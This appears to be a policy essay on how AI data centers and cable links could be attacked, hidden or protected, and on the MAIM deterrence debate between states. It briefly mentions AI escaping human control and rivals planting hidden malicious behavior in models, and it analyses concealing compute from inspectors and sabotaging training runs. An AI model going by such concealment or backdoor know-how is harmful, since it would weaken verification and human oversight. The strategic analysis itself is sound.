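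China has already used permits to influence cable routes. It has delayed or withheld approval for cables through parts of the South China Sea that it claims. One of them, SJC-2, entered service in July 2025, more than four years late. Companies responded by planning routes to Singapore and its neighbors through the Java Sea and east of the Philippines. These routes cost more but make the region less dependent on the South China Sea.

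### Links compared with buildings

A link is easier to damage than a data center and much cheaper to restore. Hsu puts the cost of the 12 Matsu repairs at $2.9 million, or about $240,000 each, while one building on a large AI campus may be worth $4.5 billion. All the subsea cables planned to enter service from 2025 to 2027 would cost a little over $14 billion, less than half the price of one gigawatt campus. An AI company that can afford several campuses can easily afford extra routes between them.

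Links are more likely to come under attack than data centers, however, because an attacker can plausibly call a damaged cable an accident, which isn't possible with a missile strike on a data hall. In NYU DRI's *Securing Global Communications*, a witness told Congress that having many cables and repairing them quickly would reduce the incentive for sabotage by limiting its effect. That seems right for a rich country with many routes, but much less so for an island with two.

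For the United States, the data centers are a greater weakness than the links between them, because the largest campuses are inland and connected by land. A crew can drive to a broken land cable, and the break doesn't damage the chips or model weights. An ally that runs its hospitals or army on models hosted overseas is more vulnerable to broken links, because it could lose the service even if every data center were intact. The ally could solve much of that problem by keeping a few server racks and a copy of the weights in its own country, if the company that owns the model accepts the added risk of theft.

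## Hiding, moving and decoying computing power

The missile submarine was the most durable Cold War solution to the vulnerability of nuclear forces. The United States sent the first one armed with Polaris missiles on patrol in November 1960, and every major nuclear power still relies on them. A submarine is easy to sink once an enemy has found it, so it survives by staying hidden. If a nuclear weapon could sink a submarine from five kilometers away, an attacker who knew only that it was somewhere in 10 million square kilometers of ocean would need about 127,000 weapons to be sure of sinking it.

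### One full shelter in 23

In September 1979 President Carter announced a plan to give land-based missiles similar protection. Trucks would move 200 of the new MX missiles, each weighing 96 tons, among about 4,600 concrete shelters in the Southwest, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. Each missile would have 23 shelters, and Soviet planners would not know which one held it.

An MX missile could carry ten warheads. In an ordinary silo, one accurate Soviet warhead might destroy all ten. Under the shelter plan, the Soviet Union would have to fire at least 23 warheads to be sure of destroying one missile, and 4,600 to destroy the whole force. If it fired 2,300, about 100 missiles would survive.

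Missile defense could further increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* reports that congressional advisers considered a low-altitude defense feasible. The defender would know which shelter held the missile and could protect only that one. If its interceptors could stop one warhead, the attacker would have to aim two at every shelter, or 46 warheads for each MX missile.

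The plan depended on keeping secret which shelters were full. If a spy or a sensor revealed them, the Soviet Union would need only 200 warheads instead of 4,600, so the empty shelters had to look, weigh and sound the same as the full ones. The Soviet Union could also build more warheads. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, warned that without limits on Soviet warheads the system might need more shelters, a missile defense or both.

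Time's *Wanted* called the MX missile plan a $40 billion "shell game", and Ronald Reagan attacked it while running for president. He canceled it in October 1981, and the Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles in old silos.

A decoy data center would cost much more than an empty shelter, because it would have to give off heat like a real one. At Epoch AI's average prices, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion, of which $1.2 billion pays for land, buildings, power and cooling. A convincing decoy would need most of that $1.2 billion, plus perhaps $44 million of electricity a year to produce the heat. Three decoys would therefore cost almost as much as a second real site, which could do useful computing. Moving the chips from one building to another would take many trucks and halt computing for days or weeks.

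### What gives a data center away

Construction is the first clue to a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that images with a resolution of 50 centimeters show the halls, substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling fans. A similar building with only loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The images cannot show how many chips are inside or what type they are, but they can help expose false announcements. At one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, the images did not match the companies' public accounts.

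Power lines are harder to disguise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says it is unlikely that any large data center gets its power through buried transmission lines. An owner could generate power on site instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. But a reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so the site would have to get rid of nearly 400 megawatts of heat rather than 130.

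Satellites can look for that heat. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images sharp enough to show when a site's cooling starts up, though this is the seller's own description.

Chips also leave records that can be traced, since so few companies make them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. This method works less well for smuggled chips, and nobody has a good count of those. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

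Any of the builders, technicians and researchers at a hidden data center might reveal its location. Such leaks may be the best chance of finding a site that satellites have missed.

### How much could stay hidden

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites should find any undeclared site above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner makes no effort to hide it. A smaller site's cooling equipment looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

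The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of a program that sorts satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. That is weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller ones.

If the owner does try to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Training a recent leading model takes roughly 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 does about a quadrillion training calculations per second at its peak, so 10,000 of them working at 40 percent of that speed would need about nine and a half months, and 100,000 would need about a month.

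A 10-megawatt limit also allows more computing as chips improve. If performance per watt rises 1.6 times a year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, the same 10 megawatts will support four times as much computing in three years. Real sites have improved more slowly. Colossus 2 does a little under twice as much computing per megawatt as a cluster of H100 chips, which date from 2022.

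In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

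If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent is 300,000, or about a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than twice that, although many smuggled chips may be in publicly known data centers. The 98.5 percent figure also assumes that both governments cooperate and open their companies' sales records, so a spy agency working alone would find fewer chips. *Additional Research for Plan A* calls the group's model of hidden projects a "current best guess" and notes that team members had different intuitions about it.

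### Five places to put the chips

The table compares the main alternatives to an ordinary campus as of early December 2026. The figures for small sites and containers come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and those for underwater sites from *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

| Option | What exists | Size (megawatts) | Hidden, or only harder to reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
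| Ordinary buildings | An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, few of them built for AI | 0.1 to 10 each | Can be hidden |
| Military bases | No AI site of publicly known size | Unknown | The purpose can be hidden, the buildings cannot |
| Mobile containers | Commercial products | About 0.1 each | Can be hidden |
| Underwater | Two Chinese projects, one only partly submerged | 2.3 near Shanghai, with 24 planned | Hard to see once running, easy to see during construction |
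| Orbit | Small test satellites, with very large plans | About 0.001 for a 2025 test | Not hidden, harder to reach |

**Ordinary buildings** are the most practical place to hide computing power. Small data centers are already common, and the chips can arrive in ordinary trucks. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. But replacing a one-gigawatt campus would take 100 sites of 10 megawatts, and each extra site means more staff who might reveal it. Training across the sites would also waste computing power, though inference would not.

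**Military bases.** A base has guards, a fence and a reason to refuse visitors, but its power lines and cooling equipment are as visible as they would be elsewhere. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a 1,500-acre military complex in Beijing, ten times the size of the Pentagon, could conceal an AI campus. The post is speculation and gives no evidence that there is an AI campus there. Putting computing on a base also removes any legal doubt about whether an enemy may attack it in war.

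**Mobile containers.** A container can hold one rack of AI chips and run on a truck-mounted generator. About 20 racks might be enough for an army's most urgent inference, which makes these containers AI's closest equivalent to a missile submarine. A frontier campus could not be housed this way, because it would need roughly 10,000 containers per gigawatt. A container running inference must also communicate with its users, and an enemy may be able to detect its radio signals.

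**Underwater.** Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the company ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now runs the only commercial sites. It has placed two modules of about 400 servers each off Hainan and wants 100 modules there. Its Shanghai site began operating in May 2026.

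Once running, an underwater data center is harder to find than one on land. At a depth of 35 meters, currents would usually spread the heat from even a 200-megawatt site so thinly that satellites could not tell it from natural variation. Listening devices would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, which usually means inside another country's waters. The hum of its transformers also resembles that of a wind farm or a ship.

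The hard part of hiding a data center underwater is installing it unnoticed. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, whose hulls require skills similar to those needed for an underwater data center, and only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centers whose owners maintained good secrecy.

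A sealed pod on the seabed is also hard to repair because it has no technicians. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 had 419 interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often fix such faults by hand. The pod cannot move and depends on a cable to the shore, so an enemy who found it could attack it as easily as any other fixed target, and perhaps with less risk of blame.

**Orbit.** The biggest plans are for space. In late November 2026 the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). A few days later Nvidia unveiled a version of its newest AI system redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett (2026), *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). It will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites, according to Wall (2026), *The heart of Starmind*.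 Google has booked a rocket for its own project, Suncatcher (Jewett (2026), *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

The computing hardware that companies have launched so far is tiny by comparison. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip, which uses about 700 watts. DCD's *Orbital data centers?* discusses whether such projects should be called data centers at all.

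Anyone with a telescope can track satellites and calculate where they will be next week. They are out of reach of drones, saboteurs and most missiles, though the United States, Russia, China and India have all shot down satellites of their own in tests. If each satellite had 100 kilowatts of chips, a gigawatt would need 10,000 of them, and shooting them down one at a time would be inefficient. But a nuclear explosion in space could damage a great many at once. An American test in 1962 disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. The attacker would also lose its own satellites, which gives some deterrence against China but less against a country with few satellites.

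### When hiding works too well

A country that hides its computing from attack also hides it from inspection. Its rival then has to guess how much there is, and if it is cautious, it will guess high. In the late 1950s, Soviet secrecy and boasting led American forecasters to expect hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs later helped show how few the Soviet Union had, but by then the United States had already ordered hundreds of its own. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had, partly because Saddam Hussein had spent years obstructing inspectors.

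Schelling's reason for welcoming well-protected Soviet submarines does not fully apply to hidden AI computing. A submarine carries the same missiles throughout a patrol, but a hidden training cluster may be producing a model that changes the balance of power, so a rival has to worry about what the cluster will make as well as whether it would survive an attack.

Supporters of Plan A conclude that both countries would be safer if each could see what the other was doing. Existing chips would move to licensed data centers that the other side could audit, and inspectors at the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, write that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, or $38 million to $380 million for a gigawatt site. Neither country would have to trust the other's word or race against a project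 that doesn't exist.

An article in War on the Rocks objects that each additional assurance from inspection may expose valuable information, but that limiting the exposure leaves doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand still more inspection.

An enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets. This hardly matters for the largest sites, whose locations are already public, but it matters more for small sites that an army might want to keep in reserve for a war.

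The MX plan partly addressed this problem. The shelters would have had roof openings so that Soviet satellites could occasionally confirm that each group of 23 held only one missile. The Soviet Union could then have counted the missiles without learning where they were during a crisis. Arms control treaties similarly limited the number of launch tubes on submarines but left the boats free to hide at sea.

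A similar rule for AI could require countries to declare every large site and allow each country a fixed number of hidden racks for military inference. Inspectors would count these racks as the chips left the factory. Twenty racks would equal about 3,600 H100s, too few to train a frontier model in any reasonable time. But if armies came to rely on AI agents and each country needed 800 hidden racks, those would equal about 144,000 H100s. That is more than Koopmanschap and Barten think a country could easily conceal today, and enough to train a leading model in about three weeks if somebody brought the racks together.

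## Should AI data centers stay vulnerable?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, advises governments to leave the largest AI projects open to sabotage and to agree with one another not to fortify them. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

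### The four claims behind MAIM

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) rests on four claims:

1. A state close to AI dominance threatens its rivals' survival. It could use the AI to build weapons that nobody can resist, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals are able to sabotage the project, because it needs huge data centers that are hard to hide or protect.
3. Rivals will do so, since they would rather risk an attack than live at another state's mercy.
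4. The leading state knows all this and therefore holds back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these claims already describe the world and that governments should work to keep them true. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave rough odds for a version in which China attacks American projects. He estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. This treats the odds as independent, but Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

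A rival would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn what the project is doing. It would then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could strike the data centers, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would probably be unnecessary. Finally, it could widen the hostilities, including by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the leading state a chance to stop before the next one. Both governments need to understand these steps in advance, or one may mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war.

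### The 1972 treaty, and building far from cities

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, is the model for an agreement not to fortify data centers. It allowed each country only two sites to defend against long-range missiles, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors at each. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. Both governments reduced that temptation by accepting that their cities would stay exposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want similar understandings about data centers, because even a rumor of a fortified site could convince rivals that a bid for dominance had begun.

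The comparison has a flaw. The treaty left cities exposed, but it did not require either side to expose the forces it would retaliate with. Both sides kept hardening silos and building submarines, and the treaty let each put interceptors around a missile field. Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects exposed. If a country's armed forces depended on those projects, this would be more like exposing its bombers than its cities.

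Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise building large data centers in remote places, as both superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people, and the victim might respond less violently. The largest AI site, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people, because xAI wanted power and a usable building quickly. Companies are unlikely to accept a worse location to reduce deaths in a future attack unless a government requires it.

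Remote sites also make an attack easier to consider. In a chapter of a 2025 collection from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller mentions the reverse tactic, in which a state places likely targets near civilians to make its threat to retaliate more believable. Few governments would openly choose that, and it is in tension with their duty to protect civilians in war. But a remote site gives up that added credibility, and a rival might be more willing to bomb a data center in a desert than one in Memphis.

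### Would falling behind threaten a state's survival?

If superintelligence would not let one country dominate the others, a rival has much less reason to attack data centers. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI that matched humans at every task would not cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. A country with well-protected nuclear forces can answer any serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, so a rival with better AI would gain only limited power over it.

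In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country would get far enough ahead. They thought China was about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months could become enormous if AI systems took over AI research entirely, a process they call an intelligence recursion. The leaders of the main AI companies expect something like this, and a government can't stake its security on their being wrong.

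Fearon makes a strong case that superintelligence would not bring quick conquest. The case is weaker over the long run, because nuclear deterrence depends on missiles getting through and submarines staying hidden, and Fearon accepts that advanced AI might improve missile defense. But governments will act on what they believe about superintelligence, whether or not they are right. Mueller therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell what the technology would do for its armed forces, though companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to oversell it.

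### Hundreds of targets or only a few

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. Mazarr's 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats its main points. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

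This is persuasive if the attacker wants to stop a whole country's AI. The five largest AI data centers, all of them American, hold very roughly a sixth of American AI computing. If the American total keeps doubling every nine months, new chips would replace that sixth in about two and a half months. The attacker would have started a war with a nuclear power to delay American AI by less time than many training runs take.

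This objection is less persuasive if the attacker wants to stop only one project. A frontier training run usually occupies a single campus or a few linked ones, so destroying those would halt it for a while. The developer could restart from saved progress if it could rent enough machines. MAIM's defenders can also point to cheaper steps on the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, which do not require a missile for every building.

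In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. He does not think attackers could reach enough hardware, because different companies own it and it differs from site to site. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

But a delay may be enough. The threat to a rival comes from the gap between its AI and the leader's, and a six-month delay would have closed the gap that Wildeford and Delaney described in 2025. If the leader were two years ahead, the same delay would change little.

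### When would a rival attack?

In the Cold War, a nuclear launch was unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent event. A country could move toward superintelligence in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line, or threshold that triggers a response, at the intelligence recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified at that point. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

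MIRI raises several problems with this line. A recursion might move too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond. Progress toward recursion is gradual, as each new model helps researchers a little more. A model trained to write better software will also be better at AI research, so AI companies' ordinary commercial work keeps moving them toward the threshold. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after training.

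Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account is also circular. A rival would get inspections by threatening to attack, but until it has them, it can't tell whether anyone has crossed the line, so it can't tie the threat to anything it can observe. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Outsiders can observe those activities, but a line there would forbid most of what AI companies now do.

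Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. This is a fair point about attacks, but it applies less well to research. A government considering a cyberattack on a power grid knows it is near a dangerous line, while an AI company training a slightly better model may not.

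### Attacking a nuclear power

A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the victim could deter an attack, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Missile strikes would be riskier still. Delaney adds that China seems to have no way to strike the United States with long-range missiles that Americans would know were non-nuclear.

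A simple comparison shows what the attacker has to weigh. Let *d* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let *w* be the chance that the attack starts a major war. If the attacker thinks domination and a major war equally bad, attacking makes sense only when

*s* × *d* > *w*

If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working and the attacker sees a 20 percent chance of being dominated, it should attack only if the risk of war is under 10 percent. Covert sabotage might carry a risk that low, but bombing an American or Chinese data center probably would not. To justify bombing, the attacker would have to be much more certain that domination was coming, which is what its spies are least able to establish.

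Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. In their view, MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it does not matter whether the attacker's own AI sites would survive or whether anyone can prove who carried out the sabotage. They also regard sabotage as self-defense against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the real aggression. They expect other governments to accept this view once they grasp the stakes, noting that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

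Norms may well change, but a country whose territory had been hit by foreign missiles would still decide for itself how to respond. The argument is most convincing for covert sabotage, where the attacker may never have to justify itself publicly.

### A strike that costs no more than stopping

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it, so the state might as well try. This objection would apply even if the threat were perfectly believable.

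Let *G* be what a state gains by reaching superintelligence first, compared with stopping voluntarily. Let *L* be the extra loss it suffers if it keeps going and rivals stop it, and *p* the chance that they succeed. Continuing pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

which means when *p* is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *L* is zero, continuing pays unless the rivals are certain to succeed. If *L* equals *G*, a 50 percent chance of being stopped is enough to make continuing a bad bet. If the prize is ten times the extra loss, the chance has to be above 91 percent.

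*L* is not zero, since a state that stops early keeps the money it would have spent, about $190 billion for a five-gigawatt site. But if leaders think the prize is lasting security, or that a rival will win it if they don't, $190 billion will look small. MIRI therefore concludes that sabotage that only delays a project is too weak to deter a determined state, so the threat would need to include punishment, such as attacks on things other than AI, which is much more dangerous. Leaders' caution might help, because they are often unwilling to stake so much on a project that will probably fail.

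The threat of attack could drain a determined state's resources and reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could also steer that state away from the riskiest methods, such as recursive self-improvement. Much of this supports slowing and exposing a race, a more modest aim than the stalemate Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described.

### The case for projects that can survive

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace held because enough of each side's forces would survive a first strike to retaliate, so neither side could gain by attacking first. Wohlstetter spent the 1950s trying to make American bombers less vulnerable to attack, whereas MAIM would deliberately keep AI projects vulnerable.

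In a crisis, if each country can wreck the other's AI project, every intelligence report about a training run may become a reason for war. A country whose project looks close to success also has a reason to hurry and hide it before an attack comes. If it finishes in time, it might be able to block any later attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government that misjudges its rival's progress has less reason to attack if an attack would achieve little.

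Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- Restraint. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- Awareness. Each side learns as much as it can about the other's progress and about accidents and misuse.
- Investment. The United States keeps up in AI, so that it never becomes desperate.
- Resilience. The country hardens, disperses, hides and defends its AI sites, and prepares the rest of society for cyberattacks and other harms that AI makes easier.

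Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever path its development takes, and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible.

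This case has the same weakness as hidden computing. Unlike a submarine, a protected AI project may produce something that changes the balance of power. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields and with long delays before a discovery becomes a weapon or a product, so no single moment would let one country dominate. That would leave a rival little reason to attack and make protection harmless. But if he is wrong and the rival can see it, the rival might break a promise not to attack within a week.

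Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter as much as reality. He judged in 2026 that neither government expected a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

### Vulnerability as reassurance

Mueller's chapter for Perry World House sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects by what they change for the attacker.

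| Approach | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect (denial) | An attack is less likely to work | The owner pays in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever is left unprotected |
| Threaten (punishment) | An attack costs more | The threat may not be believable, and a covert attacker may expect to escape blame |
| Reassure and reward | Leaving the project alone looks better | Reputations change slowly, and governments break promises |

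Staying vulnerable on purpose belongs in the last row, because it reassures a rival that they could punish bad behavior later. Mueller thinks this works only if the rival believes they could do severe damage. Nuclear weapons guarantee that because a few warheads can do so much harm, but American AI is so large and has so many spare parts that keeping it vulnerable enough would take deliberate effort. Private companies own most of it, so Washington would have to persuade or force them to stay exposed.

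Companies are already linking distant campuses because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Under MAIM, a government might have to restrict such links. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM accepted this point and suggested that states might agree to keep their computing concentrated even after they no longer needed to.

Mueller observes that nobody can maximize protection and vulnerability at once. He recommends measures that help one approach without hurting the others. For example, spare capacity and the ability to trace a covert attack to its source threaten nobody.

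### Vulnerable only to a superpower

MAIM does not require data centers to be vulnerable to every attacker. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a commentary on the MAIM paper, recommends putting protection against terrorists ahead of protection against superpowers. Nets, jammers and spare parts already fit this advice, since they do little against a superpower. Dispersal and copying also help against weaker attackers, and the table shows how they would affect a superpower.

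| Measure | Effect on a superpower trying to stop a project |
|---|---|
| Spreading out inference | Little, if training stays in one place |
| Copies of saved training progress | Shortens the delay if the owner can find other chips |
| Spreading out training | Forces it to hit several sites at once |

An agreement could ban burying data centers deep underground and spreading training across sites, while allowing other kinds of protection. This would be closer to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty than a ban on all protection, since that treaty permitted a small missile defense. Burial is easy to police because digging takes years and satellites can see it. It is much harder to detect training spread across sites, since a linked campus looks the same from above whether it is training a model or answering users.

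Missile defense shows how such a compromise can fail. In 1967 Robert McNamara announced a limited system meant to stop a small Chinese attack but not a Soviet one. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defenses against countries like North Korea, and Russia has complained ever since that those defenses could grow. Protecting data centers with nets and jammers would raise less suspicion, because these cannot be expanded into a defense against heavy missiles. Protecting them with batteries of long-range interceptors would raise the same suspicion that missile defense did.

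Partial vulnerability also leaves the project open to attack by more than one superpower. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. But each additional country that can attack adds another chance of error. To use invented numbers, suppose three countries can each stop a project, and each has a 3 percent chance a year of attacking because it has misread the situation. The chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years is 37 percent, compared with 14 percent if only one country could attack.

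Still, protection against weaker attackers seems the easiest part of the debate to settle. It guards data centers against the kinds of attacks that have happened so far, and it barely weakens MAIM. Knowing that a terrorist could burn down an American data center doesn't reassure a Chinese planner, and the United States might blame China for such an attack.

### Hardened buildings and open networks

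In principle, a government could fortify its buildings and leave rivals only cyber sabotage, since fortification does not stop hackers or bribed employees. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer cyber sabotage to physical attack because it leaves fewer traces and causes less diplomatic trouble. It would also be less likely to kill people, so the victim would be under less pressure to retaliate.

Sabotage may achieve too little. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to the last good copy when something breaks. If they notice sabotage after ten days, they lose ten days, so delaying them by six months would take 18 such successful attacks. Sabotage that went unnoticed until the end of a 90-day run would waste all 90 days, and a poor result would not prove sabotage, because training is unpredictable. But once developers suspected an attack, they would check more carefully, and the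 delay might be as short as the one Stuxnet caused.

An attacker might gain more by creating doubt than by doing damage. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious behavior in American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use those models in its armed forces. A false claim would be easy to make and could be very hard to disprove.

Relying on cyber sabotage also means keeping networks penetrable. Delaney lists this among the policies a MAIM supporter might adopt. Companies would leave their security too weak to keep out the most capable states, so that a worried rival could see what they were doing and would not have to use missiles. But companies want better security for commercial reasons, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Others may also find a weakness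 that a Chinese intelligence agency can use, and stolen model weights can be copied endlessly.

If a government wanted to preserve some vulnerability, strong buildings with penetrable networks would be safer than vulnerable buildings with secure networks. A rival that could neither spy on a project nor quietly disrupt it would have missiles as its only remaining option. But cyber sabotage alone would probably only slow a superpower's project. That could be enough when two countries are a few months apart in AI development and are already negotiating.

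### How people behave in exercises

Nobody has tried to enforce MAIM, so exercises are some of the only evidence of how officials might act. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and academics.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. They first received intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches people across most tasks. They then learned that a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and wanted government support.

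Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required shortcuts around normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The groups also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims they were given, and wanted the government to be much better at checking such claims.

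This gives some support to MAIM's prediction that governments will act forcefully if they believe in a decisive advantage. It also supports the critics, because the advisers did not all share that belief and had to act on claims they could not easily verify. The scenario was about American policy in general, not about whether to attack data centers, and it was run only six times.

Other exercises have included sabotage. Abecassis reports in *Refining MAIM* that teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret in two tabletop games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stop AI development in any game, though he cautions that he had seen only a limited number.

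RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated than if they both defected. With made-up payoffs, cooperation might give each country 3 and mutual sabotage only 1, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Each country then gains by sabotaging, and both end up with 1. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes made the competition worse. The effect of repeated rounds is a little surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Like MAIM, the model predicts that states will sabotage each other, but in its basic version this leaves both worse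 off than cooperation would.

### What the two governments have discussed

Hendrycks and Khoja want the United States and China to talk regularly about which AI projects would provoke a response. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

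The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released afterward included this.

There is no public sign that they discussed attacks on data centers, either to rule them out or to say what would provoke one. The incident channel could still be useful if a training run failed for unknown reasons and one side suspected the other of causing it.

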